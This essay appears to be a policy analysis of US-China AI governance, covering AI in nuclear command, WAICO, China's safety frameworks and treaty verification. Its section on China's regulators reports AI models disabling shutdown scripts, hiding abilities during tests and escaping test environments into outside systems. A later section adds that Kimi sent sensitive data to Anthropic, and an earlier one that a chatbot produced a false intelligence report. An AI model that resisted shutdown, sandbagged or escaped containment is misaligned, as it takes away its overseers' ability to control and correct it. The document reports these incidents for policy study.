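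This gap matters because armed forces are bringing AI into the work that precedes a decision. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) surveyed AI in the nuclear forces of China, India and the United States, and reports that the technology enhances China's command, communications, intelligence and surveillance. Official positions were so unclear that SIPRI relied heavily on technical, media and industry reports to work out where each country might be keeping humans in control.

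Finally, the statement provides no means of checking compliance. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a person or a program evaluates a warning inside a bunker. An inspector would have to examine the software of the most secret systems either country owns, and might learn how to disable them. The owner could also install different software the day after the inspection.

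### How AI can shape a decision that a person makes

In a hypothetical crisis, a Chinese satellite detects a burst of heat over the North Pacific. An AI program compares the signal with past launches, rules out a fire or reflected sunlight, and labels it a missile attack. Another program combines that label with reports of American bomber movements, estimates that the missiles will destroy China's silos in 20 minutes, and ranks three responses. The top-ranked response is to launch before the warheads land. An officer reads the list to China's leader, who has a few minutes to choose and picks the top option, and crews launch China's missiles.

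A human made the decision, so China has kept its commitment. But the leader never saw the heat signal, doesn't know which reports the software discarded, and chose from a list the software wrote. If the label was wrong, every later step was a reasonable response to an attack that wasn't happening. China's promise not to strike first gives no protection here, because the leader believes the United States has already struck.

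Leaders deciding whether to use nuclear weapons would be under time pressure. The US Defense Department says China can detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds and alert its commanders within three to four minutes. It also says China trained for rapid launches in December 2024, the month after the Lima meeting.

Armed forces guard against false alarms by comparing separate sensors, a protection that AI could weaken. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a satellite system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. False alarms are then 100 times as common as real ones, so an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being genuine. If a radar is just as reliable and makes its mistakes independently, both systems will raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days.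 When both report an attack, the chance that it is real therefore rises to about 99%.

That calculation holds only if the two alarms err independently. If one AI program interprets both the satellite and the radar data and makes the same mistake with each, the second alarm adds almost no evidence and the chance of an attack stays near 1%, but the commander still sees two confirmations. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, partly because ground radar had not confirmed it. If a program had already merged the two sources, he might not have seen that they disagreed.

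People may also stop looking for such disagreements. Defense One (2026) describes research at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in which people who used AI chatbots spent less and less time checking the answers and relied on answers they knew were wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender." A Princeton paper found that chatbots' agreeable manner gave users false confidence. Neither study tested nuclear officers, who train for false alarms, so the effect in a command center could be much smaller. But a rule that a human must decide provides less protection if the human usually accepts the machine's recommendations.

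### The false report about a Chinese ship

In a similar case outside nuclear command, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 after a chatbot wrongly indicated that it was carrying nuclear components. The mistaken intelligence report had circulated across the US military, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

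The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific who had asked a chatbot to analyze the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). Officials discovered the use of AI only just before the planned operation, when they looked more closely at the report, according to extracts from CNN's article in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

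One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war." The second claim is one person's judgment, and a boarding might have led to no more than a diplomatic protest. The whole account relies on anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying or where it was going, and that US Central Command did not immediately comment.

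The Lima statement did not apply, because nobody was deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon. The case is still relevant because humans were involved at every stage, so a rule requiring human control would not have changed what happened. An analyst asked the chatbot the question and passed on the answer, and officers acted on it. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the chatbot misled the military while under direct human supervision.

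But humans also caught the mistake, which is a good reason to insist on keeping them involved. They had time to check the claim's source, however, whereas a leader in the missile scenario would have only minutes. Nuclear commanders are also unlikely to act on one analyst's report. So the incident shows that an AI error can get far through a modern military without anyone noticing that AI was involved, but it is little evidence of how often this would happen in nuclear command. Meanwhile, the pressure to use AI is growing. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers." Officials could easily see a second review of an intelligence report as such a barrier, even though it can catch mistakes.

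### What came after Lima

Governments have done little to turn the Lima sentence into a firmer commitment. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Older nuclear agreements were weakening. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. In May a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed final document.

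After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent described a broader understanding. He said the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," where "SI" means AI in general (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding covers much more than Lima did, because armed forces make many decisions that don't involve nuclear weapons. But his wording shifted during the interview from "any military decisions" to "major military actions," and later to no "major military operation" being launched without a human. A drone that selects and attacks a single truck might violate the first version but comply with the other two. Air defenses that fire automatically at incoming missiles raise the same problem.

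The evidence for this understanding is also weaker than the evidence for Lima. Both governments published almost the same sentence in 2024, whereas the 2026 agreement was described on television by one American official and does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Even if both leaders were sincere, requiring a human to be "involved" would not have prevented the false report about the ship.

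### Does Lima support the case for a treaty?

The Lima statement is modest evidence that the two governments can bargain over AI during other disputes, as a treaty would require. Xi criticized American export controls at the same meeting, and NHPR reports that Biden's team was urging the incoming administration to keep them. China still agreed to the sentence on nuclear weapons, soon after refusing the Seoul text. This suggests that a Chinese refusal in one setting need not be final.

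The Lima statement is much weaker evidence that either government would accept limits on AI it wants to build. Neither country is known to have wanted a machine that could launch nuclear weapons on its own, and both have strong reasons to keep that power with their leaders. China became somewhat less reluctant to discuss nuclear weapons, and the United States made no concessions. A treaty limiting AI would require both to abandon projects they value.

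Some arms control specialists see AI in nuclear command as a promising area for further agreement. Perry World House (2026), a global affairs center at the University of Pennsylvania, has started a project to find measures that Beijing and different American leaders might accept. It acknowledges that governments have disavowed algorithms that launch weapons fairly easily but have not made formal commitments against them. It thinks the fast pace of AI is less of an obstacle than people suppose, because militaries take years to absorb new technology, so an agreement reached now could shape systems that are still changing. Commercial companies' testing practices are also partly public, so governments could refer to them in an agreement without exposing secret programs.

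Both governments could usefully extend the promise to the analysis and recommendations that reach a leader. For example, they could pledge that no single AI program will interpret all the sensors used to confirm an attack. Such a pledge would be hard to verify, but it would address the way AI is likely to enter nuclear decisions. Perry World House suggests that agreement may be easier on AI in nuclear command than on other questions about AI. If that is right, an agreement there would be only limited evidence that the two countries could agree to stop building more powerful AI.

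## What has China proposed for governing AI worldwide, and how did the United States respond?

China's proposals for governing AI worldwide matter to the treaty strategy because a government that wants global rules on AI might accept limits on its own companies. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang followed it with an action plan and a proposal for a new international organization. By November 2026, 38 countries had joined the organization as founding members, but the United States had not.

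### The 2025 action plan

Li announced the plan in Shanghai on July 26, 2025. The White House had released its own strategy, America's AI Action Plan, only days before, as the American National Standards Institute noted in ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). The full Chinese text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), has 13 points, grouped here by aim:

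| Aim | Point | What China asks for |
|---|---|---|
| **Development and access** | 1 | Wide participation in building digital infrastructure and spreading AI |
| | 2 | Joint research and fewer "technology barriers" |
| | 3 | AI in factories, farms, hospitals and schools |
| | 4 | More clean power, networks and data centers, with help for poorer countries |
| | 5 | Open-source communities that share software and technical documents |
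| | 6 | Lawful flows of data across borders, shared data sets and protection of privacy |
| | 7 | Chips and algorithms that use less energy |
| | 9 | Early use of AI in public services, with regular safety assessments |
| | 12 | Joint laboratories, training and data sets for developing countries |
| **Standards** | 8 | More dialogue among national standards bodies and a role for the international ones |
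| **Safety** | 10 | Risk assessment, testing, shared information and emergency response |
| **The United Nations and other forums** | 11 | The UN as the "main channel", with support for its new scientific panel and global dialogue on AI |
| | 13 | Forums where companies, researchers and governments can meet |

Nine of the 13 points are mainly about spreading AI and the things needed to build it. The plan does not name any country as the source of the "technology barriers" in point 2, but the best-known ones are American export controls.

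Standards are partly a commercial matter because they help determine which products work together, and a country's companies can sell abroad more easily if they already meet them. China would leave much of the standard-setting to established bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, in which American companies also take part.

Under the one point devoted to safety, governments would assess risks promptly, sort AI systems into tiers, build a system for testing them, share information about threats, and prepare for emergencies. Riskier systems would presumably face stricter rules, but China doesn't say which systems belong in the top tier. The last two measures resemble the incident channel that China and the United States agreed on 14 months later.

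The plan doesn't bind China to anything. It uses phrases such as "we need to" and "we encourage", and it has no deadlines. It calls for AI to be controllable, but it doesn't single out frontier models or mention superintelligence or military AI. It doesn't limit how capable a model may become, give anyone the right to inspect Chinese data centers, or set a penalty for ignoring it. If a Chinese company trained the most powerful model in the world and released the weights the next day without testing them, China would have ignored its own advice on risk assessment but broken no commitment to anyone. China's domestic safety rules do bind its companies, but Beijing can change those rules on its own.

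### The World AI Cooperation Organization

At the same Shanghai conference, Li warned that AI could become a "monopoly" and offered the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as a forum for all countries, rich or poor, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. That November, Xi promoted the idea at the APEC summit, whose leaders' sessions Trump skipped. When WAICO launched, Xi described it as an answer to the call of the Global South (the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America), according to Botswana Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

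Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the organization's founding agreement on July 16, 2026, with the UN secretary-general watching. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives Shanghai as the organization's seat. Asia Times (2026) reports Chinese media claims that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations at that month's conference. These are almost certainly the 28 co-signatories, who joined one organization rather than making 28 separate deals. The same commentators said the partnerships had frightened Washington into seeking AI talks, but this can't fully explain the talks because Trump and Xi had agreed to them in May, two months before the signing.

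Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on July 30 and 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists the 37 members as of August. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. India, Japan, the United Kingdom and every European Union country are missing. Joining doesn't necessarily mean siding with China. Kazakhstan signed in July, weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains.

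WAICO's powers are modest. It covers only civilian AI, according to Magliveras (2026), an international law professor who reviewed the agreement article by article. The organization is to match countries that want AI with suppliers, help members build skills, encourage open-source software, and coordinate members' strategies, rules and technical standards. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to reach consensus. If it can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum, and if all 26 voted, 18 could carry a decision.

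Magliveras suggests that WAICO could issue legally binding principles without a new treaty. So far this is only a possibility, and the agreement does not list inspecting laboratories, capping training runs or punishing members among WAICO's functions. A member that disliked a rule could leave with a year's notice. If the Council approves, WAICO may take money from companies and individuals as well as governments, so an AI developer could help fund the body that coordinates rules for its products.

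The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature voted to ratify it on November 6, 2026, according to the decision published by Xinhua. Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members. The agreement therefore needed two more ratifications. WAICO could then start work with only three full members, and the other signatories would have to complete their own procedures before becoming full members.

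### What American officials said

America's AI Action Plan came out before China's plan, so it wasn't a reply, but it took a position on the questions China raised. It recommended exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that discuss AI rules. On the day it came out, Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to set up a program for exporting complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. Like China, the United States was offering AI to other countries, but as a product to buy rather than through a new organization.

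The United States made its bluntest official statement at the UN Security Council in September 2025, when Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said it totally rejected attempts by international bodies to impose centralized control and global governance on AI. The United States still sent Katie Strickland, an adviser from Kratsios's office, to the first meeting of the UN's global dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in July 2026 with all 193 member states invited. She spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). In June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

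The United States wants other countries to adopt its AI rules, but doesn't want an international body to write rules for American companies. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States would put American best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

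Trump restated the position in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, in front of Xi and the other APEC leaders. The two available versions of the speech differ on the kind of regulation he opposed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, quotes him as saying "we oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", his name for AI in general. *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*, from the Turkish state agency Anadolu, gives the phrase as "globalist regulation".

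A president who opposes "globalist" rules could still accept rules at home or a deal with China alone, while one who opposes "robust" rules of any kind could hardly sign a treaty that limits American companies. The "globalist" version fits better with Kratsios's speech and with Trump's remark during the same visit that he and Xi had agreed on the need for joint guardrails. But in both versions Trump went on to reject anything that would control AI, which sounds broader than an objection to the UN. He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said its bad elements needed careful management.

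The United States has refused to give an international body control over American models, but neither China's action plan nor WAICO would do so. The Trump administration may fear that harmless institutions will grow into powerful ones, or it may simply not want China to lead them.

### A safety opening or a bid for influence?

Some of China's conduct since 2025 suggests a real interest in cooperating on safety. China included testing and emergency response in its plan before the United States agreed to discuss either, and later accepted the incident channel. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, called on organizations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models.

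China's heavy emphasis on development doesn't prove that its interest in safety is insincere. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN collected before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group that ranked building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A Chinese government that sincerely wanted support for safety rules would therefore have good reason to lead with data centers and training courses.

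Others see WAICO as a bid for influence. CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia, argues that WAICO attracts members by treating safety and governance largely as a matter of giving AI capabilities to countries that lack them. It adds that erratic American decisions about foreign access to Anthropic's models make China look like the steadier supplier. Most of WAICO's members have limited technology, so when the organization matches buyers with sellers, many of the sellers will presumably be Chinese. SESEC compares the arrangement to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonizing technical standards first among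 WAICO's main functions.

China also called the UN the main channel for AI governance and then founded a separate body in Shanghai, WAICO, which Caixin Global (2026) describes as operating outside the UN system. One of WAICO's stated purposes is to support the UN's work, so the two positions don't quite contradict each other. But a country usually has more say in a new organization it hosts than in the UN, where it is one of 193 members.

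The evidence that China mainly wants relief from chip controls is weaker. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times listed access to technology and looser export controls as what China truly cares about, and the Fudan University analysis describes chips as the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in AI talks. Neither is an official statement. WAICO can't lift American export controls, though it may help China present them as unfair to poorer countries. In May 2026, Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, but none had been delivered by late that month. Trump said China preferred to develop its own chips, while the Fudan analysis attributed this to the American conditions, which included a share of the revenue and testing on US soil.

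On the present evidence, a desire for influence explains more of what China has proposed than concern for safety does. It explains the nine points on development, the choice of members and the Shanghai headquarters. But China could easily want both to lead the world's AI institutions and to avoid an AI disaster.

### What would settle the question

WAICO's first budget and working groups will be better evidence of China's motives than the addition of a 39th member, which China would welcome whatever its motives. The case for a safety opening will get stronger if they are for testing for dangerous abilities and reporting incidents, and weaker if they are mostly for arranging sales and teaching officials to use Chinese models.

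The best evidence that China wants more than influence would be a decision to give up an advantage, which a government that only wanted influence would be unlikely to make. For example, China could let testers from a country outside WAICO examine a Chinese frontier model before release, or make a company hold back the weights of a model that had failed a safety test, even though the company would lose customers to its rivals.

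Another useful sign would be whether China's interest in safety changes with the chip controls. Beijing came to the September 2026 talks even though chips were off the agenda, which is mildly encouraging. It would be much more encouraging if China kept sending truthful warnings about AI incidents after Washington sharply tightened the controls. If China lost interest in shared testing once Washington lifted the controls, its safety proposals would look like a way to get them lifted.

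A similar test of Washington's motives is whether it would take up the testing and information-sharing in point 10 through the bilateral dialogue, which would not require joining WAICO or giving the UN any authority. If it refused, it would seem to object to limits on AI in general, not only to global institutions.

### How close the proposals come to a treaty

China's proposals fall far short of both the halt that Scher and colleagues drafted and the milder treaty that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes. That treaty would set a threshold of computing power above which developers would face strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would supervise audits of models and of developers' security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. China has not proposed a computing threshold, outside audits or a power to stop projects.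 Its closest proposal, in point 12, is a suggestion that countries build platforms for recognizing each other's safety assessments. This could develop into outside audits if China let foreigners assess its own frontier models.

Some of China's proposals would make a treaty harder to enforce. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues depends on tracking AI chips and restricting research, whereas China wants computing power, data and open-source AI to spread. If dozens more countries had large data centers, inspectors would have many more places to watch. China does limit one of its calls for openness to "non-sensitive" technology, which could allow dangerous work to stay closed, but it doesn't say which technology counts as sensitive.

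WAICO also lacks the members it would need to limit frontier AI. Tanner and colleagues cite an estimate by the UN's scientific panel that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A WAICO cap on the size of training runs would restrain China and hardly anyone else, so Beijing has little reason to propose one. A limit on both countries would have to come from their direct talks or from a forum that Washington takes seriously.

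Scher and colleagues expect countries to reach their proposed agreement in stages. An early stage could include common tests and incident reports like those China has proposed. These would make later limits easier to check, but China could support them for years without intending to accept any limits.

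## Do the two governments believe that superintelligence is near and dangerous?

A government that thought superintelligence was impossible or decades away would have little reason to stop building AI or sabotage a rival's. A treaty requires leaders to fear losing control of their own AI, and deterrence requires them to fear a rival's superintelligence. Entente requires Washington to take superintelligence seriously enough to protect a lead, and would probably go more smoothly if Beijing did not take it seriously at all.

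Outsiders have to infer these beliefs from what the governments say and do. Speeches are easy to make and may really be meant for voters or a foreign government. Plans show where officials intend to put money and effort. Rules that a government enforces on its own companies are better evidence, because they can slow those companies down. Intelligence assessments might be better still, but most are secret.

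### Beijing's plans are about using AI

China's main AI policy since August 2025 has been AI Plus, a plan by the State Council, China's cabinet, to spread AI through the economy and government. Cowhig (2026), in a translation with commentary, describes it as an umbrella strategy rather than a single funding program. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its best-known targets are for adoption. Smart devices and AI agents are due to pass 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The State Council set no comparable target for the capability of Chinese models. The Communist Party's October 2025 recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan also stress AI Plus and leadership in industrial uses of AI.

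Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, thinks the plans reflect what officials believe. Beijing sees AI as "a general-purpose technology, not a 'god-in-a-box'", Tse told AFP in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*. On this view, AI is hugely useful and can be managed through regulation, like electricity or the car.

The plans are decent evidence of Beijing's priorities. A government that expected superintelligence to decide its contest with the United States would probably have set a goal for reaching it. But a secret program would not appear in a published plan, and AI Plus includes automated research and development, which could speed up work on AI itself.

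### Chinese regulators have put loss of control in writing

Chinese officials have considered since at least 2024 that AI could escape human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea through successive versions of a national AI safety framework. In the 2024 version, the drafters wrote that they could not rule out that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. In 2025 they added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website linked this to threats to human survival.

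China's top leadership has also addressed the subject. Xi told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. In a July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and said that AI should always remain under human control (Xi 2026, *Full text*).

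A third version of the framework followed on September 14, 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote it with research institutes and companies under the internet regulator's guidance. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI already shows signs of recursively improving itself, and that its speed and direction might go beyond what humans can predict and control. This is close to the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

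The committee is also worried by recent model behavior. Some models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, and others hid their abilities once they detected a test. Some broke out of a test environment and into outside systems, which appears to be a reference to a July incident in which escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The framework grades each risk by where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it, and matches the safeguards to the grade. An appendix covers agents, which can act on their own.

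But TC260 also makes promoting innovation the first priority, and lists foreign export controls among the safety risks because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. "Safety" in a Chinese policy document can therefore mean protection from Washington as well as from runaway AI, so counting how often the word appears would overstate how much Beijing fears runaway AI.

The framework is guidance rather than law (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). The legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise companies, in an interview carried by 华侨网 (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). China's firmer rules mostly concern other dangers. Public AI services must pass a government security review and register before launch, and nobody may make an AI avatar of a person without consent. In May 2026 the internet regulator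 and other agencies issued guidelines requiring developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behavior by agents. These guidelines come closest to a rule against loss of control, but there is no well-known case of a Chinese regulator holding back a model because it might escape.

State-backed researchers have gone further than regulators. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks from frontier models, including loss of control. The laboratory also tested models and reported that none had crossed its red lines. This work shows that state-backed scientists take the danger seriously, but it is weaker evidence that the politicians who fund them do.

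### The spy chief's fears

The day before the new framework came out, the internet regulator's journal published an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. He listed six major risks from AI. The first was to "political security, institutional security, and ideological security", because hostile forces could use AI to produce rumors cheaply and in bulk.

Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote that such abilities put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk, though he did not allege that anyone had used the models against China. This is good evidence that Beijing fears American AI, because Chen runs the agency that would have to deal with the attacks, and other Chinese officials had reasons to play down American technology. It does little to show that Beijing fears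 American superintelligence, since Chen was writing about what people could do with existing models.

Despite the minister's warning, China dismissed American proposals to slow AI development (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Officials may think the danger is manageable, or they may suspect that the proposals are a trick. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that China worries "security" could become a tool to restrict its technology.

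### Is China racing toward superintelligence?

People who think so have evidence too. In Cowhig's translation, Chen calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition" and says China must mobilize resources nationwide and achieve a systemic leap in its AI capabilities. US intelligence agencies judged in their March 2025 threat assessment that China almost certainly had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030.

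Some Chinese companies state their aims more openly than their government does. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said in interviews that the company is pursuing AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a starting point and that superintelligence was the goal. Beijing has not told either company to stop. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reports that officials met Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting access to frontier models. That would suggest Beijing regards the models as strategic assets, though the report is thin and the officials may just have been worried about hackers.

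Much of the disagreement is over what "racing" means. China is plainly competing to lead in AI. It has not publicly adopted superintelligence as a national goal, and neither Chen's article nor the American intelligence judgment shows that it has privately done so. China's lower spending doesn't prove that it has no such goal, because export controls limit the chips it can buy, and it might spend no more even if it were racing to build superintelligence.

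Beijing probably wants to lead in useful AI while letting ambitious companies pursue superintelligence. That may not reassure Washington much, because if Alibaba came close to succeeding, Beijing could take over the project within days, regardless of the five-year plan.

Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that more influential figures in China than in America seem to doubt that today's language models can scale up to superintelligence. If these skeptics are wrong, China could be caught by surprise and might suddenly start racing, with little time to make its systems safe.

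### What American officials believe

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the boldest official American call for a race. Its first recommendation was a program like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI, which it defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That definition is close to superintelligence. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. But the commission only makes recommendations, so its report shows what some specialists in Washington believed rather than what the government did.

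The Trump administration also talks of a race, and titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". Much of the plan is about building data centers, adopting AI and exporting American products, all of which a government could want without expecting superintelligence.

Trump has said fairly clearly that he does not share the fear of losing control of AI. In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Trump answered that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some guardrails might be needed, but said that "whoever wins with AI wins". Days earlier, he had rejected warnings of human extinction and put staying ahead of China first (Business Standard, 2026, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human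 extinction*).

These were offhand remarks to reporters, and a president with an election coming might play down a frightening subject regardless of what he believed. But his policy fits the remarks. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that the government's reviews of new models were still voluntary in October, though the administration reserved the right to step in if a company ignored safety concerns. The administration's toughest known step, pressing Anthropic to disable two models, followed a hacking incident rather than a fear that the models would escape.

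Treasury Secretary Bessent's views are harder to determine. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By mid-September he was open to discussing "shared risks" with Beijing, even though the administration had flatly rejected a slowdown (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). In October he told Axios that his talks with Vice Premier He had covered uncontrolled agents and terrorists' use of AI. Asked about executives who feared losing control of their models, he said, "Well, then they should slow down."

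Bessent's answer is only limited evidence that he takes loss of control seriously. He left the decision to the companies and said that the government wanted "safe acceleration". He had also become the chief negotiator with China on AI, a job that requires him to find common ground. Still, he could have dismissed loss of control as a fantasy, as Trump did.

The administration's use of "SI" as a new name for AI is not evidence that it believes superintelligence is near or dangerous. ChinaTechNews quotes Bessent as saying in a November speech that more risk management would be needed "as SI advances", but he meant AI in general. Shi and Liu (2026) reported in Xinhua, in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, that the same speech was about a dialogue on "artificial intelligence".

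### What had changed by late 2026

Officials on both sides now worry about AI agents that hack or act without permission. In 2024 such incidents were mostly predictions. By September 2026, besides the intrusion at Hugging Face, the Chinese model Kimi K3 had escaped from a British testing environment, and programmers in California said they had used AI to build a worm that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, China's main messaging app. Tse told AFP that such "warning shots", and the automation of AI development, had made AI a higher priority for Beijing.

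The evidence for this shared worry is fairly firm, because it comes from officials with different jobs in rival governments and both governments agreed to an incident channel. The evidence that Beijing thinks AI could one day escape control altogether is moderate, since regulators have described this risk in writing three times but have based few binding rules on it. Very little public evidence shows that either leadership expects superintelligence within a few years, and neither government has published a date or a probability for it.

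### How each side could misread the other

Chinese analysts could mistake American companies' ambitions for a state project. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as an extension of American state power. Analysts who think this way would now see company heads promising superintelligence, a commission asking for a Manhattan Project and a president who calls all AI "super intelligence".

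American officials could make a similar mistake about AI Plus and China's talk of national mobilization. They may also underestimate how much Chinese regulators already know. Bessent said of China's open-weight models, "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are". He cited a case in which Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. The incident may well have alarmed Beijing, but its regulators had been writing about loss of control for two years.

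Each error would damage the strategies differently:

| Error | Treaty | Entente | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington wrongly thinks Beijing is racing to superintelligence** | Washington refuses limits that Beijing might have accepted | The coalition hurries and spends less of its lead on safety | Washington threatens or sabotages projects that pose little danger |
| **Washington wrongly thinks Beijing is not racing** | Washington accepts weak inspections | The coalition relaxes its chip controls too soon | Washington misses the bid it meant to stop |
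| **Beijing wrongly thinks American safety warnings are a trick** | Beijing rejects limits as a way to hold it back | Beijing refuses the coalition's terms and tries harder to catch up | Beijing sees no danger to deter until very late |
| **Beijing wrongly thinks Washington is running a superintelligence project** | Beijing demands proof that no secret project exists | Beijing may act before the coalition can use its lead | Beijing may attack a company's ordinary data center |

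The last error could cause a war even if superintelligence never arrives. Patell and Guest argue that a government might take preventive action because it believes a rival is about to gain overwhelming power, even if such power is technically impossible. They suggest that the United States could make its promises of restraint more believable, for example by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into its AI models' rules. But a government's aims can change with its personnel, so Beijing would have to trust future presidents as well as the current one.

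The opposite error matters just as much for deterrence. Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. This is partly a forecast, because Delaney expects Chinese awareness to grow as AI improves. Chen's article supports the forecast a little by showing that the head of China's main spy agency follows individual American models closely and regards them as a threat. A fear of American superintelligence would probably begin with this kind of concern.

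## What would an AI treaty have to check, and could either side check it?

Even if both governments feared superintelligence, each would want to know that the other had stopped building it before doing the same. Treaty advocates have worked out in some detail what verifying this would require. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has 15 articles, with numerical limits on training and a plan to register almost every large group of AI chips in the world.

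*A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a three-phase plan. Countries would first pass laws to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. These laws would, among other things, ban AI that improves other AI and require licenses for large models. New international institutions would then keep rivalry between countries from undermining these restrictions. Finally, researchers would work out how to build very powerful AI that stays under human control. The first phase relies on national regulators with some independence from politicians, which is hard to imagine in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party. The draft by Scher and colleagues depends less on such regulators, because American and Chinese inspectors would check each other's countries directly.

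### What the draft would allow and forbid

Training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which developers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The draft sets its limits in this unit (10²² is a 1 followed by 22 zeros):

| Size of run (FLOP) | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Free | Free |
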